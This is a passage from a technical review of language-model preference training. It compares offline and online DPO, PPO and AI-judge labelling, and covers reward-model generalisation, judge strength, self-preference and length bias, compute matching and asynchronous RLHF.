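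The loss is identical, so it is hard to see how optimisation could be easier unless on-policy samples make the best policy easier to find. If they do, more of them should help further. The researchers tested this by adding the posts from the SFT dataset to the prompts for online DPO. They say this nearly tripled the training set, though the dataset sizes they list suggest a factor closer to 2.3. The win rate rose from 56.1 to 56.6 for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 for the larger one.

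These small gains show that the online arm had enough prompts, but not whether the original on-policy pairs had made optimisation easier, because that benefit could have levelled off before the extra posts were added. The offline arm was also still improving in its second pass, so running more offline passes until the win rate stopped rising would have tested the optimisation hypothesis more directly.

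The gap might also arise because reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The summaries in the human preference data came from many models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset. The 1.4-billion-parameter SFT model wrote two summaries of each post, and GPT-4o picked the better one. If variety were the cause, the gap should shrink on this dataset.

| Training data for the first stage | Offline DPO | Online DPO from the SFT model | Online DPO from the offline policy |
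|---|---|---|---|
| human preference pairs | 49.7 | 56.1 | 59.3 |
| SFT model's summaries, GPT-4o labels | 56.8 | 58.8 | 65.2 |

The researchers emphasise the last column, where an online round still adds 8.4 points to the offline policy, only slightly less than the 9.6 points with human data. But with one pass each, the lead fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. They find this drop unsurprising because both arms now train on the SFT model's summaries and differ mainly in who labels them.

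If the lead in the main experiment mostly disappears once offline DPO trains on the SFT model's own summaries, much of it may have come from the source of the responses rather than from having a reward model. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the labels changed too. GPT-4o both labelled the new pairs and judged the final summaries, which could have raised offline DPO's win rate by itself.

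The 8.4-point gain from the further online round is harder to explain away. Extra training could account for part of it, because the comparison is between two passes and one, and there is no second offline pass on this dataset to compare against. But on the human data, a second offline pass added only 2.5 points.

### Reward models and policies as classifiers

A separate reward model may score responses more accurately than the implicit reward inside a policy. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than an ordinary reward model to data unlike the training data. Swamy and colleagues point out that such a comparison changes two things at once, because DPO's scorer is local rather than global and also includes a reference model.

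They separated the two by training a third scorer, a local reward model without a reference. The table gives the likelihood that each scorer assigned to labellers' choices on held-out pairs. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Scorer | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO policy (local, with reference) | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Local reward model, no reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Global reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

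The global reward model does best at both sizes, but most of its advantage over the DPO policy comes from removing the reference, which accounts for 61% of the difference at the smaller size and 82% at the larger. The rest comes from scoring a response as a whole instead of token by token.

The likelihoods depend on the size of a scorer's margins as well as on how often it ranks pairs correctly. In the earlier sky example, the DPO policy ranked response A above response B with a margin of 0.3 inside $\sigma$, which gives a likelihood of 0.57. A policy that ranked every held-out pair correctly by that margin would still score lower on this measure than the 1.4-billion-parameter global reward model. The DPO policy's low likelihoods may therefore partly reflect small margins, which $\beta$ directly affects.

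The training settings also differed. The global reward model had ten times the learning rate of the two local scorers and half their batch size, so it made twice as many updates in its single pass. The researchers had found that DPO worked better with a low learning rate, but a rate that suits a policy may not suit a classifier.

Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem of confidence because it uses only the ranking. The researchers had each scorer choose among up to 25 summaries from either the SFT model or the offline DPO policy. With enough summaries to choose from, the order of the scorers matched the table, with the global reward model first. This is good evidence that the reward models were better judges of the policies' own summaries, although the different learning rates could still have contributed.

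Even the DPO policy got better results by ranking its own summaries and keeping the best. So a policy can have an ability to judge quality that its ordinary output doesn't fully use, and an online round lets it use more of that ability.

### A simple judge and a complicated writer

None of this explains why a reward model would learn better than a policy from the same checkpoint and data. Swamy and colleagues propose that judging responses is often simpler than writing them, a difference they call the generation-verification gap. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

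The March version uses a maze as an example. Learning a reward model only requires data showing that people prefer any path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while learning a policy directly requires data showing the best direction at every point in the maze.

Text has a similar structure. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy must choose each token before the rest of the response exists. In the case without a reference model, the best probability for the next token $a$ depends on every response that could follow from it:

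$$\pi_r(a\mid x,y_{<h}) \propto \sum_{y\ \text{starting with}\ (y_{<h},\,a)} e^{r(x,y)}$$

Suppose a response has two words, and three continuations are possible after each first word. After "blue" their rewards are 2, 0 and 0, and after "green" they are all 1. The sums of $e^r$ are 9.4 and 8.2, so the best policy starts with "blue" 54% of the time. With summaries of up to 53 tokens, as in the experiment, the sum covers an enormous number of continuations. A local reward model such as DPO's has to learn these token probabilities from the preference pairs, while a global one has to learn only $r$.

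Swamy and colleagues argue that a simpler target can need less data because neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. The classical argument depends on searching a smaller set of functions, so it doesn't apply here, where the reward model and the policy are the same size.

If that holds, the first stage finds a relatively simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for it. The two stages search only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models, while offline DPO searches among all policies. The researchers prove that the two-stage result best fits the preference data within that smaller set, provided the reinforcement learning stage loses nothing.

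The evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write comes from best-of-N sampling with reward models of different sizes. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model selected summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. Larger reward models did not help a 1.4-billion-parameter policy either, but making the policy larger improved results.

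This may be specific to summarisation. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, which included maths and reasoning, a larger reward model did select better answers in best-of-16 sampling. Model size is also only a rough measure of a function's complexity, since a large network can learn a simple function.

### Removing the difference

If the explanation is right, online DPO should lose its advantage where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, one with simpler writing and one with more complicated judging.

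In the first experiment, the model writes two-word summaries. If a response were a single token, the policy's token scores would equal the rewards apart from a constant, so learning the scores would be the same as learning the rewards. Two-word summaries come close to this case. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, labelled them, supplied the reference summaries and judged the results on 6,000 posts.

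In the second, the reward is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the model's summary in the same order. The model never sees the reference. Judging summaries perfectly would require knowing the reference for every post, and anyone who knew it could write the ideal summary by copying it.

The table compares these tasks with the two earlier datasets. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1, and the other rows are win rates.

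| Task | Offline DPO | Offline DPO, second pass | Online DPO from the offline policy | Gain from the online round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human labels | 49.7 | 52.2 | 59.3 | +9.6 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o labels | 56.8 | – | 65.2 | +8.4 |
| Two-word summaries | 21.9 | – | 23.2 | +1.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.358 | 0.352 | −0.002 |

The gain almost disappears on both tasks, as predicted. The lower starting point doesn't explain the small gain on two-word summaries. The online round raised their odds of winning by 8%, compared with 47% for ordinary summaries with human labels.

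But other explanations predict the same result. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of what the policy might write. This leaves much less room for uncontrolled drift, and less for fresh samples to add. At a temperature of 0.1, the 25 two-word summaries of a post probably repeat a few phrases, so the online round would have little contrast to learn from.

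The ROUGE-L task changes the offline arm too. Its pairs are now also the best and worst of 25 summaries from the SFT model, ranked by true ROUGE-L score. Offline DPO therefore trains on its own model's summaries and gets the widest contrast within each pair. Only the online arm had these advantages in the main experiment. The gap might have closed for that reason even if judging had remained easy.

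ROUGE-L is also hard for the reward model to predict because its input doesn't include the reference summary used to compute the score. The model can learn general features, such as the usual length of a reference, but often cannot tell which of two summaries of a new post is closer to the reference. If online DPO depends on accurate labels, it should fail here whether or not judging is easier than writing in general.

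A stronger test would vary only how hard the summaries are to judge. Both arms would use summaries of ordinary length, drawn from the same model and selected in the same way. The reward would range from a simple rule to a complicated one that the reward model could still learn.

Swamy and colleagues describe the result as a failure to falsify their explanation, not a confirmation. Of their hypotheses, only this one fits all their experiments, but they designed the last two tests around it and did not work out what the rival hypotheses would predict for those tests. Several small causes, such as better pairs, better regularisation and a better judge, could together produce the same results.

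With enough preference data, a policy could learn directly what to write everywhere, so the online advantage should eventually vanish. The researchers tested this in the March version by training both arms on different fractions of the dataset, and online DPO led by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points. They suggest that summarisation needs far more data than they had. That is possible, but a narrowing gap would also have fitted their explanation, so the constant gap adds little support. The lead is also well above the 6.4 points that the ICLR version reports for the same comparison on the full dataset.

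### Rival accounts of the reward model's advantage

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) offers another reason why a reward model might learn better than a policy. It compares explicit reward models with policies used as implicit reward models. The two share a language model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward. The paper finds, through theory and experiments, that implicit reward models rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens.

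The way each score is computed makes this plausible. An implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of particular words. If training makes "the cat slept" more likely, the probability of "the kitten dozed" may not rise much, because it uses different words. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of the text, in which the two sentences may be close together. The paper reports that implicit reward models often generalise worse when the wording shifts, and also on data like the training data, which matches the held-out results of Swamy and colleagues.

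On this account, the policy's weakness at judging responses comes from the form of its score, not from the difficulty of writing them. The two accounts would predict different results on a task where writing is as easy as judging but good responses can be worded in many ways. If token-level cues are the problem, the reward model should still generalise better there. Neither the two-word task nor ROUGE-L provides that test, because the two-word task leaves little room for rewording and ROUGE-L rewards exact wording.

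*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) drops the assumption that the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions. In its experiments, a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model learned from safety preferences, and another GPT-2 model supplied the true reward. The reward-model pipeline outperformed DPO when the reward model could represent the true reward but the policy could not represent the best policy. DPO did better when the reward model was less expressive than the policy. A small or badly designed reward model can therefore make the pipeline worse than DPO.

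The same work supports the claim that reward models need less data. A DPO policy and an ordinary reward model were trained from the same SFT model on smaller and smaller samples of the preference data. As the samples shrank, the reward model increasingly outperformed the DPO policy at learning the reward on both tasks. This agrees with the idea that judging is easier to learn, but it doesn't identify the reason for the difference. Swamy and colleagues found no such trend in win rates when they varied the amount of data.

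How capable the judge must be also seems to depend on the task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with a language model judge as the reward model. Its main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on the policy's responses. The policy did no better with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained in the same way than with an untrained judge of that size. The researchers conclude that the judge must be more capable than the policy.

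Swamy and colleagues found the opposite for summaries, where a small reward model selected as well as a large one. The two experiments also differ in method, since Swamy and colleagues only selected among finished summaries, while the other experiment trained a policy against a judge that writes out a verdict. But if checking mathematical answers takes a larger model than judging summaries does, a reward model of the policy's own size may be enough for summaries but not for mathematics.

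## Labels from an AI judge during training

Swamy and colleagues' information argument doesn't apply to an AI judge, which can be a much larger model than the policy and can add information that isn't in the preference data. Guo and colleagues trained policies on labels from an AI judge and beat offline DPO by a wide margin, but they changed both the labeller and the responses, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

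### One step of online AI feedback

The method follows the online DPO cycle of sampling, labelling and updating. It samples two responses per prompt, and a judge model labels the pair. The judge is given the prompt, both responses and a description of what makes a response good, and its preference is measured by the probabilities it assigns to the answers "1" and "2". It evaluates each pair in both orders, and the average of the two results determines the label.

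Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders offsets any bias towards a particular position. Suppose the judge prefers response A with a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, so A is labelled as preferred, whereas using only the second order would have given that label to B.

Guo and colleagues tried three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). With $\Delta_\theta$ as the same margin that IPO uses, the SLiC loss is

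$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ 1 - \beta\,\Delta_\theta)\big]$$

It pushes the margin up at a constant rate and stops once the margin reaches $1/\beta$.

### Online against offline training

The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and continuing Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Three human raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the average score decided which policy won. The middle columns are percentages of comparisons.

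| Task | Loss | Online wins | Tie | Offline wins | Online quality | Offline quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | DPO | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Summaries | IPO | 64.8 | 31.5 | 3.7 | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries | SLiC | 71.4 | 27.0 | 1.6 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The percentages match whole numbers of wins out of 91, 54, 63, 99 and 78, so each row is probably based on fewer than 100 comparisons. The leads are still far too large to be due to chance. For DPO, Guo and colleagues compared the best policy from each arm. This helps the offline arm, because its win rate on summaries dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps while the online arm's kept rising.

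The offline arm kept the datasets' human labels instead of having PaLM 2-L relabel the pairs. The two arms therefore differ in who wrote the responses, how recent the responses were and who labelled them, and the table cannot show how much each difference contributed.

Guo and colleagues also trained two summarisation policies with reinforcement learning, one using a reward model trained on human labels and the other using one trained on PaLM 2-L's labels. When raters picked the best of four summaries, they chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, the human-label policy 6% and the AI-label policy 3%, with ties in the remaining 26%. Switching from human to AI labels did not help here, at least when the labels were used to train a reward model rather than to train the policy directly.

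Another online DPO run took its labels from the reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's labels. It beat reinforcement learning with the same reward model, but won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO labelled directly by PaLM 2-L. Both online DPO runs used fresh responses and the same loss, so the difference must come from the labeller. Guo and colleagues suggest that the reward model stayed fixed while the policy changed, and so failed to generalise to the policy's newer responses. It may also have been a weaker judge than PaLM 2-L from the start.

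### How strong does the judge need to be?

Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with smaller judges. The figures are online DPO's win rates against four other policies, as evaluated by Gemini Pro, another Google model.

| Judge | vs SFT model | vs offline DPO | vs RL, AI labels | vs RL, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3 | 35.8 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9 | 46.7 | 52.5 | 63.9 |
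| PaLM 2-L | 95.2 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 87.5 |

Online DPO did worse than offline DPO when the judge was the same size as the policy. Human raters saw a smaller gap, scoring online DPO 3.41 and offline DPO 3.46. Online DPO beat offline DPO only with the largest judge, so fresh responses alone were not enough. They may still have helped by making up for labels that were worse than the human ones.

A judge also doesn't have to be stronger than the policy to give useful feedback. Labels from PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy, produced a policy that beat the SFT model 82% of the time. This fits Swamy and colleagues' idea that judging a summary is easier than writing one.

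A weak judge did better in another setting, where the policy was PaLM 2-S and the task was helpfulness. Online DPO beat offline DPO in 59.4% of comparisons when the smaller PaLM 2-XS was the judge, and in 89.3% when PaLM 2-L was. Both the task and the policy differ from those in the summarisation experiment, so it is unclear why the weak judge did better.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a similar comparison with newer models. It trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments, with rewards from either Haiku 4.5 itself or the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Both judges can use the same grading prompt, but Opus can also reason for up to 32,000 tokens before scoring, so the judges differ in both model strength and thinking time.

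### Imitating the judge instead

If much of the gain comes from a strong judge, the policy might learn as much by copying the judge's own answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They noticed that popular SFT datasets contain answers from GPT-3.5, while the labels for preference training come from the stronger GPT-4, so an improvement after preference training could just make up for the weaker SFT data.

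One study compared several ways of using about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT. The usual pipeline used 10% of the prompts for SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and the other 90% for offline DPO with GPT-4's labels. Each DPO pair contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the SFT model. A simpler method used all the prompts for SFT on GPT-4's answers, with no preference training. The study evaluated each model with the original AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

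Compared with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, the usual pipeline raised the win rate by more than 10 points for every base model except Llama 7B. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the usual pipeline for every base model. Sharma and colleagues also ran the full pipeline with GPT-4 as both the source of the SFT answers and the judge. This did little or no better than SFT on GPT-4's answers alone. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

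For Mistral 7B, DPO added 14.4 points after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, and PPO added at most 3.4. The paper reports an advantage of about 20 points for SFT on GPT-4's answers, but doesn't make clear whether this is over the starting model or over PPO. SFT on GPT-4's answers beats DPO by about 6 points if the baseline is the starting model, and by about 9 if it is PPO.

PPO's poor result here is weak evidence against PPO. Sharma and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA) to save compute, and they suspect their limited budget held PPO back. The reward model may also have been poor at ranking two answers by the policy. It predicted 84% of GPT-4's held-out labels, but each pair contained one GPT-3.5 answer, so it could have done well partly by recognising GPT-3.5's writing.

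A toy problem in the paper shows how imitation can outperform preference training. There are 100 possible responses. A teacher model's responses centre on the 80th percentile of quality and a student's on the 40th. Preference labels on pairs of the student's own responses can only move it towards the best of what it already writes, whereas imitating the teacher moves it directly towards better responses. If the student sometimes wrote responses above the 80th percentile, preference training could outperform imitation.

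Another experiment kept GPT-4 as the judge but varied which SFT model wrote one of the two responses in each pair. GPT-3.5 always wrote the other. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with its own SFT model's answers and 68.5% with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so neither difference is clear, but the swap changed only half of the responses.

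Guo and colleagues had no arm that trained PaLM 2-XS on PaLM 2-L's answers, so these results raise the possibility that their online gains came partly from transferring the larger model's ability. However, Sharma and colleagues did not test online DPO, and a policy might learn more from a judge that keeps comparing its newest responses than from labels on a fixed set. They also warn against extending their result to human feedback, because people may recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one.

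### When the labeller also scores the result

If an AI judge slightly prefers answers that end with an offer of further help, a policy trained on its labels learns to add one. If the same judge then compares this policy with one trained on human labels, it scores the first policy higher for these offers, even if people see no difference in quality between the two policies.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) defines a closely related problem, in which a student model scores higher because the model that generated its training data is related to the model that judges it. Sharma and colleagues used the same model as labeller and evaluator to give AI feedback the best chance of working. But that choice also favours SFT on GPT-4's answers, since GPT-4 then judges a model trained to write like GPT-4. The repetition with Claude has the same weakness, because Claude was the evaluator.

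Language models appear to favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models rate their own outputs above texts that human annotators consider equally good. When fine-tuning made a model better or worse at recognising its own text, this preference strengthened or weakened in proportion. The bias is hard to measure, though. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may be right to always prefer its own answers to a much weaker model's, and that early measurements did not separate such cases from real bias.

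Using a different judge for evaluation reduces the problem. Guo and colleagues used Gemini Pro to score policies that PaLM 2-L had helped to train, and found the same pattern for summaries with either evaluator. However, Google developed both models, so they may share some preferences. *SP^2DPO* (2026) also uses different models for labelling and evaluation, but its labellers include GPT-5-mini and its evaluators include GPT-4-turbo, both from OpenAI.

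Evaluation by human raters avoids any bias from similarity between models. Benchmarks with checkable answers need no judge, and they can reveal damage that win rates miss. *Random Is Hard to Beat* ran online DPO on harmlessness prompts with several judges, each of which also scored the policy trained on its labels. With DeBERTa, a weak judge, win rates often passed 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. With Skywork, a stronger reward model, accuracy fell less but win rates were also lower, so comparing win rates alone would have favored DeBERTa.

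Gemma 2B lost an average of 12.4 points of benchmark accuracy with DeBERTa, but results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 14.1) because training collapsed with some seeds and not others. A comparison can also reverse on a checkable benchmark without a collapse, as it did for PPO and DPO on IFEval in the experiments of Ivison and colleagues.

### Length that passes for quality

Online DPO also made PaLM 2-XS write much longer responses. Both human raters and AI judges tend to prefer longer responses, so switching from an AI judge to people doesn't remove this bias. Guo and colleagues sorted each policy's summaries into six groups by length and found that online DPO had the highest human ratings at a given length. This is good evidence that length doesn't explain online DPO's whole lead, although the summaries in one group may come from different posts, some easier to summarize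 than others.

They also changed the judge's prompt to favour short answers on the helpfulness task. One prompt reduced the average response from about 120 tokens to 90, and the human quality score fell from 4.08 to 3.72. Another reduced the average to 40 tokens, and the score fell to 3.26. The 90-token policy still scored above offline DPO's 3.44, and even the 40-token policy scored slightly above the SFT model's 3.19. The lower scores may reflect a real loss of quality rather than length bias, because very short answers often leave out something useful. A correction that removes the whole effect of length can therefore also remove real quality.

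*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the correction used in AlpacaEval 2. It fits a model of the judge's choices, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{model preferred}\mid x) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta\ell + c_x)$$

where $a$ reflects the policy's quality, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length from the reference answer and $c_x$ adjusts for the instruction. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta\ell$ set to zero. For example, with $a$ = 0.2, $b$ = 0.5, $\Delta\ell$ = 1 and $c_x$ = 0, the judge prefers the policy 67% of the time, but the corrected figure is 55%. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

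The correction for length is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct to obey length limits, then varied the limits on the same benchmark. The model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. A lead of a few points between two policies whose responses differ in length could therefore still be due to length.

### Separating the labels from the responses

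A two-by-two design would separate the labeller from the source of the responses. The scores here are invented:

| | Original labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | 50 | 54 |
| Fresh responses | 55 | 65 |

Judge labels alone add 4 points and fresh responses alone add 5. Together they add 15, so their interaction accounts for the other 6. Comparing only the run with neither change to the run with both would show the 15-point gain, but not how much of it came from the labels, the responses, or their interaction.

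To fill the top-right cell, the judge only has to relabel the existing pairs. The bottom-left cell is harder to fill, because the original labellers would have to assess new responses throughout training. Researchers usually replace the labellers with a reward model trained on the original labels, as Swamy and colleagues did in their main experiment, but the reward model's mistakes then affect the result.

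*CroCo* (2026) compares the two cells on the right, using the Skywork reward model instead of an AI judge. The table lists it with other studies that fill at least two cells.

| Study | Cells filled | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | fixed with original labels, fresh with judge labels | labeller and responses change together |
| Tang and colleagues | fixed and fresh, original labels | a proxy trained on the fixed pairs labels the fresh ones |
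| Geng and colleagues | fixed, original and judge labels | the original labels come from model size, not people |
| Li and Khashabi | fixed and on-policy, same reward model | the policy's responses come from before training |
| *CroCo* | fixed and fresh, same reward model | no arm with original labels |
| *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* | fixed and fresh, same weak labeller | the labeller trained on the original fixed pairs |

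Swamy and colleagues nearly filled all four cells when they repeated their experiment with labels from GPT-4o, but it judged the SFT model's summaries instead of the original ones.

In *CroCo*, offline DPO outperformed online DPO on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 by step 200 and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting model and varied more. The paper argues that online training let the policy exploit features that the reward model overvalued, whereas a fixed dataset limited this effect. If so, the online policy's reward-model score should have kept rising while its task results stayed flat. The gap is small, and the result comes from one model and one language.

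Guo and colleagues' largest judge, PaLM 2-L, needed no training on a particular set of pairs, unlike the weak labeller in the table, so its labels may have remained more reliable as the policy changed. Relabelling their fixed pairs with PaLM 2-L and running offline DPO again would show how much of the 82% win rate depended on fresh responses.

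## Matching compute, samples and freshness

Online DPO and PPO do more computation than offline DPO, which could account for part of their lead. A fair test would give both arms the same budget, but a training run uses up several resources at once:

- Human labels: the preference pairs that people have judged.
- Generated responses: those that the policy writes for training.
- Gradient steps: the updates to the policy.
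- Total compute: the arithmetic operations in the whole pipeline, including those that train the reward model.
- Wall-clock time: the hours from start to finish on given hardware.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 60,000 human-labelled pairs, uses each prompt once and updates the policy after every 64 prompts. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the policy, the reward model and PPO's value network are the same size, that all responses are equally long and that processing prompts takes no compute.

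*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates that a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2ND$ operations for a forward pass over $D$ tokens and $4ND$ for a backward pass. With one forward pass over one response as the unit, the costs per prompt are:

- DPO loss, 8 units: each of the two responses needs a forward pass through the policy, another through the reference model, and a backward pass that costs 2. *When and What to Teach* (2026) counts DPO in the same way.
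- Reward-model training, 6 units: a forward and a backward pass for each of the two responses.
- Sampling, 2 units per response: one to generate it and one to score it.
- PPO, 11 units: 2 to sample one response, 3 for its probabilities under the policy and the SFT model and for the value predictions, and 6 to update the policy and the value network.

If online DPO generates $k$ responses per prompt and trains on the best and worst, its cost relative to offline DPO is

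$$\frac{6 + 2k + 8}{8}$$

| Training | Human-labelled pairs | Generated responses | Policy updates | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 60,000 | 0 | 938 | 1.0 |
| PPO, 1 response per prompt | 60,000 | 60,000 | 938 | 2.1 |
| Online DPO, 2 responses | 60,000 | 120,000 | 938 | 2.3 |
| Online DPO, 25 responses | 60,000 | 1,500,000 | 938 | 8.0 |

All four arms are matched on labels and updates, but the last uses eight times as much compute as the first. Swamy and colleagues' main comparison was also unequal in compute, with equal gradient steps but 25 samples per prompt. Their second offline pass only doubled the offline arm's compute, so most of the difference remained.

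Matching in the other direction, by limiting the online arm to the compute of one offline pass, puts that arm at a disadvantage. The reward model would use three-quarters of the compute, leaving enough to run online DPO with two responses per prompt on only 10,000 prompts. If the reward model used no compute, the same total would cover 40,000 prompts.

The exact ratios depend on which operations are counted. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) counts $10N$ operations per generated token for reinforcement learning with GRPO, including $2N$ for recomputing the token's probability. *SFT-then-RL* leaves out that recomputation and counts $8N$. Neither figure includes a learned reward model.

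Comparing wall-clock time can give a very different result from comparing compute. Ivison and colleagues' PPO run and its reward model took about nine times as long as DPO. If the DPO time covers their usual three passes, the compute model above implies that PPO needed about 30% fewer operations. Differences in hardware and software could contribute, but much of the gap arises because PPO's policy has to generate each response one token at a time, whereas DPO can process all of an existing response's tokens at once. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this sequential generation as the main bottleneck for both PPO and GRPO.

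The difference can be even larger when a response involves several turns. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model on tasks with tools and simulated users. In its experiments, a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a step of the paper's offline DPO variant took only 1.6 times as long as an SFT step.

### How old can the responses be?

Generating responses less often would save time, but the policy would learn from older ones. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this harms training with different losses. They trained Pythia policies to summarise Reddit posts. A 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the preference data and scored the results.

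Each run used the same reward model and made 256 updates on batches of 512 samples. The researchers varied $N$, the number of batches that the policy generated before training on them. When $N$ was 1, every response was on-policy. When $N$ was 64, the policy generated responses four times per run, and the last batch in each round was 63 updates old when the policy trained on it.

PPO beat the other methods with fresh responses and did almost as well with $N$ at 2, but its win rate fell as $N$ increased further. RLOO also deteriorated. Old responses hurt online DPO much less, and it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount with $N$ at 64.

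With the same number of updates, PPO reached a lower win rate when it trained on older responses. But when Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence, all values of $N$ followed roughly the same curve. Older responses seem to have slowed PPO down without increasing the KL divergence for a given improvement, so a longer run might have recovered some of the lost win rate.

Online DPO samples two responses per prompt and PPO only one, which could have explained the difference. The researchers therefore tested the best-of-2 loss, which also samples two responses but only imitates the better one. It lost much of its performance as $N$ increased, so they suggest that contrasting the two responses makes online DPO more robust.

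Tang and colleagues found that shuffling an online run's data did no visible harm under the best-of-2 loss, which seems to contradict this result. But their shuffled data included responses from late in the run, when the policy was already good, and a new policy could improve by imitating them. With $N$ at 64, all the responses in a round come from the policy at the start of that round, so imitation can build on an improved policy only four times. Responses from an older, weaker policy may therefore do more harm than out-of-order responses from a stronger one.

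Larger policies also tolerated old responses better. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even the run with $N = 64$ ended close to the best result. Increasing the size of the reward model did not have this effect. Tang and colleagues also found that the penalty for shuffling shrank with policy size on most tasks, but their larger policies had shorter runs, a confound that is absent from this experiment.

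### Generating and training at the same time

This tolerance is useful for asynchronous training. In synchronous training, the processors that generate responses sit idle while the policy updates, and the training processors sit idle during generation. One unusually long answer can hold up a whole batch, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Noukhovitch and colleagues run the two stages at the same time, so the policy trains on responses from one step earlier while the generation processors produce the next batch.

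They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot and with Rho-1B on GSM8K. The chat scores are win rates against human-written answers, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the GSM8K scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task and loss | Score, synchronous | Score, asynchronous | Minutes, synchronous | Minutes, asynchronous | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, online DPO | 57.2 | 57.2 | 213 | 154 | 28% |
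| Chat, PPO | 53.0 | 52.6 | 507 | 446 | 12% |
| GSM8K, online DPO | 52.2 | 52.6 | 218 | 129 | 41% |

A delay of one step thus had almost no effect on the scores. For the chat run with online DPO, the paper's main text reports a reduction from 230 to 142 minutes, a saving of 38%. The saving can't exceed the time of the shorter stage. A synchronous chat step took 21 seconds for generation and 33 for training, so perfect overlap would have reduced the total from 54 seconds to 33. In practice, the step took about 39 seconds because the two stages slowed each other down.

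The summarisation experiments also showed a time saving, about 25% with the largest policy, but their synchronous arm used slower generation software. That figure therefore reflects both overlap and faster software. In the chat and GSM8K experiments, both arms used the same fast generator.

Saving time doesn't necessarily require old responses. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that overlaps generation and training while remaining strictly on-policy.

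The chat runs also help test whether extra compute explains PPO's advantage. PPO and online DPO used the same reward model and number of samples, but PPO took more than twice as long and had a lower win rate, which shows that a method can use more time without producing a better policy. The comparison is weak evidence about the losses themselves, because the researchers took nearly all of PPO's settings from online DPO, and PPO's answers were shorter, averaging 220 tokens compared with 286.

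Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried doing more work in whichever stage was faster. When generation was slower, they made two or three updates on each batch, which raised the win rate per generated sample for the smaller policies. When training was slower, they generated four responses per prompt instead of two and kept the best and worst. This roughly doubled the reward gap within each pair, and the policy reached the same win rate with half as many updates. In both cases, the policy drifted further from the SFT model.

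### Refreshing every 5, 10 or 100 updates

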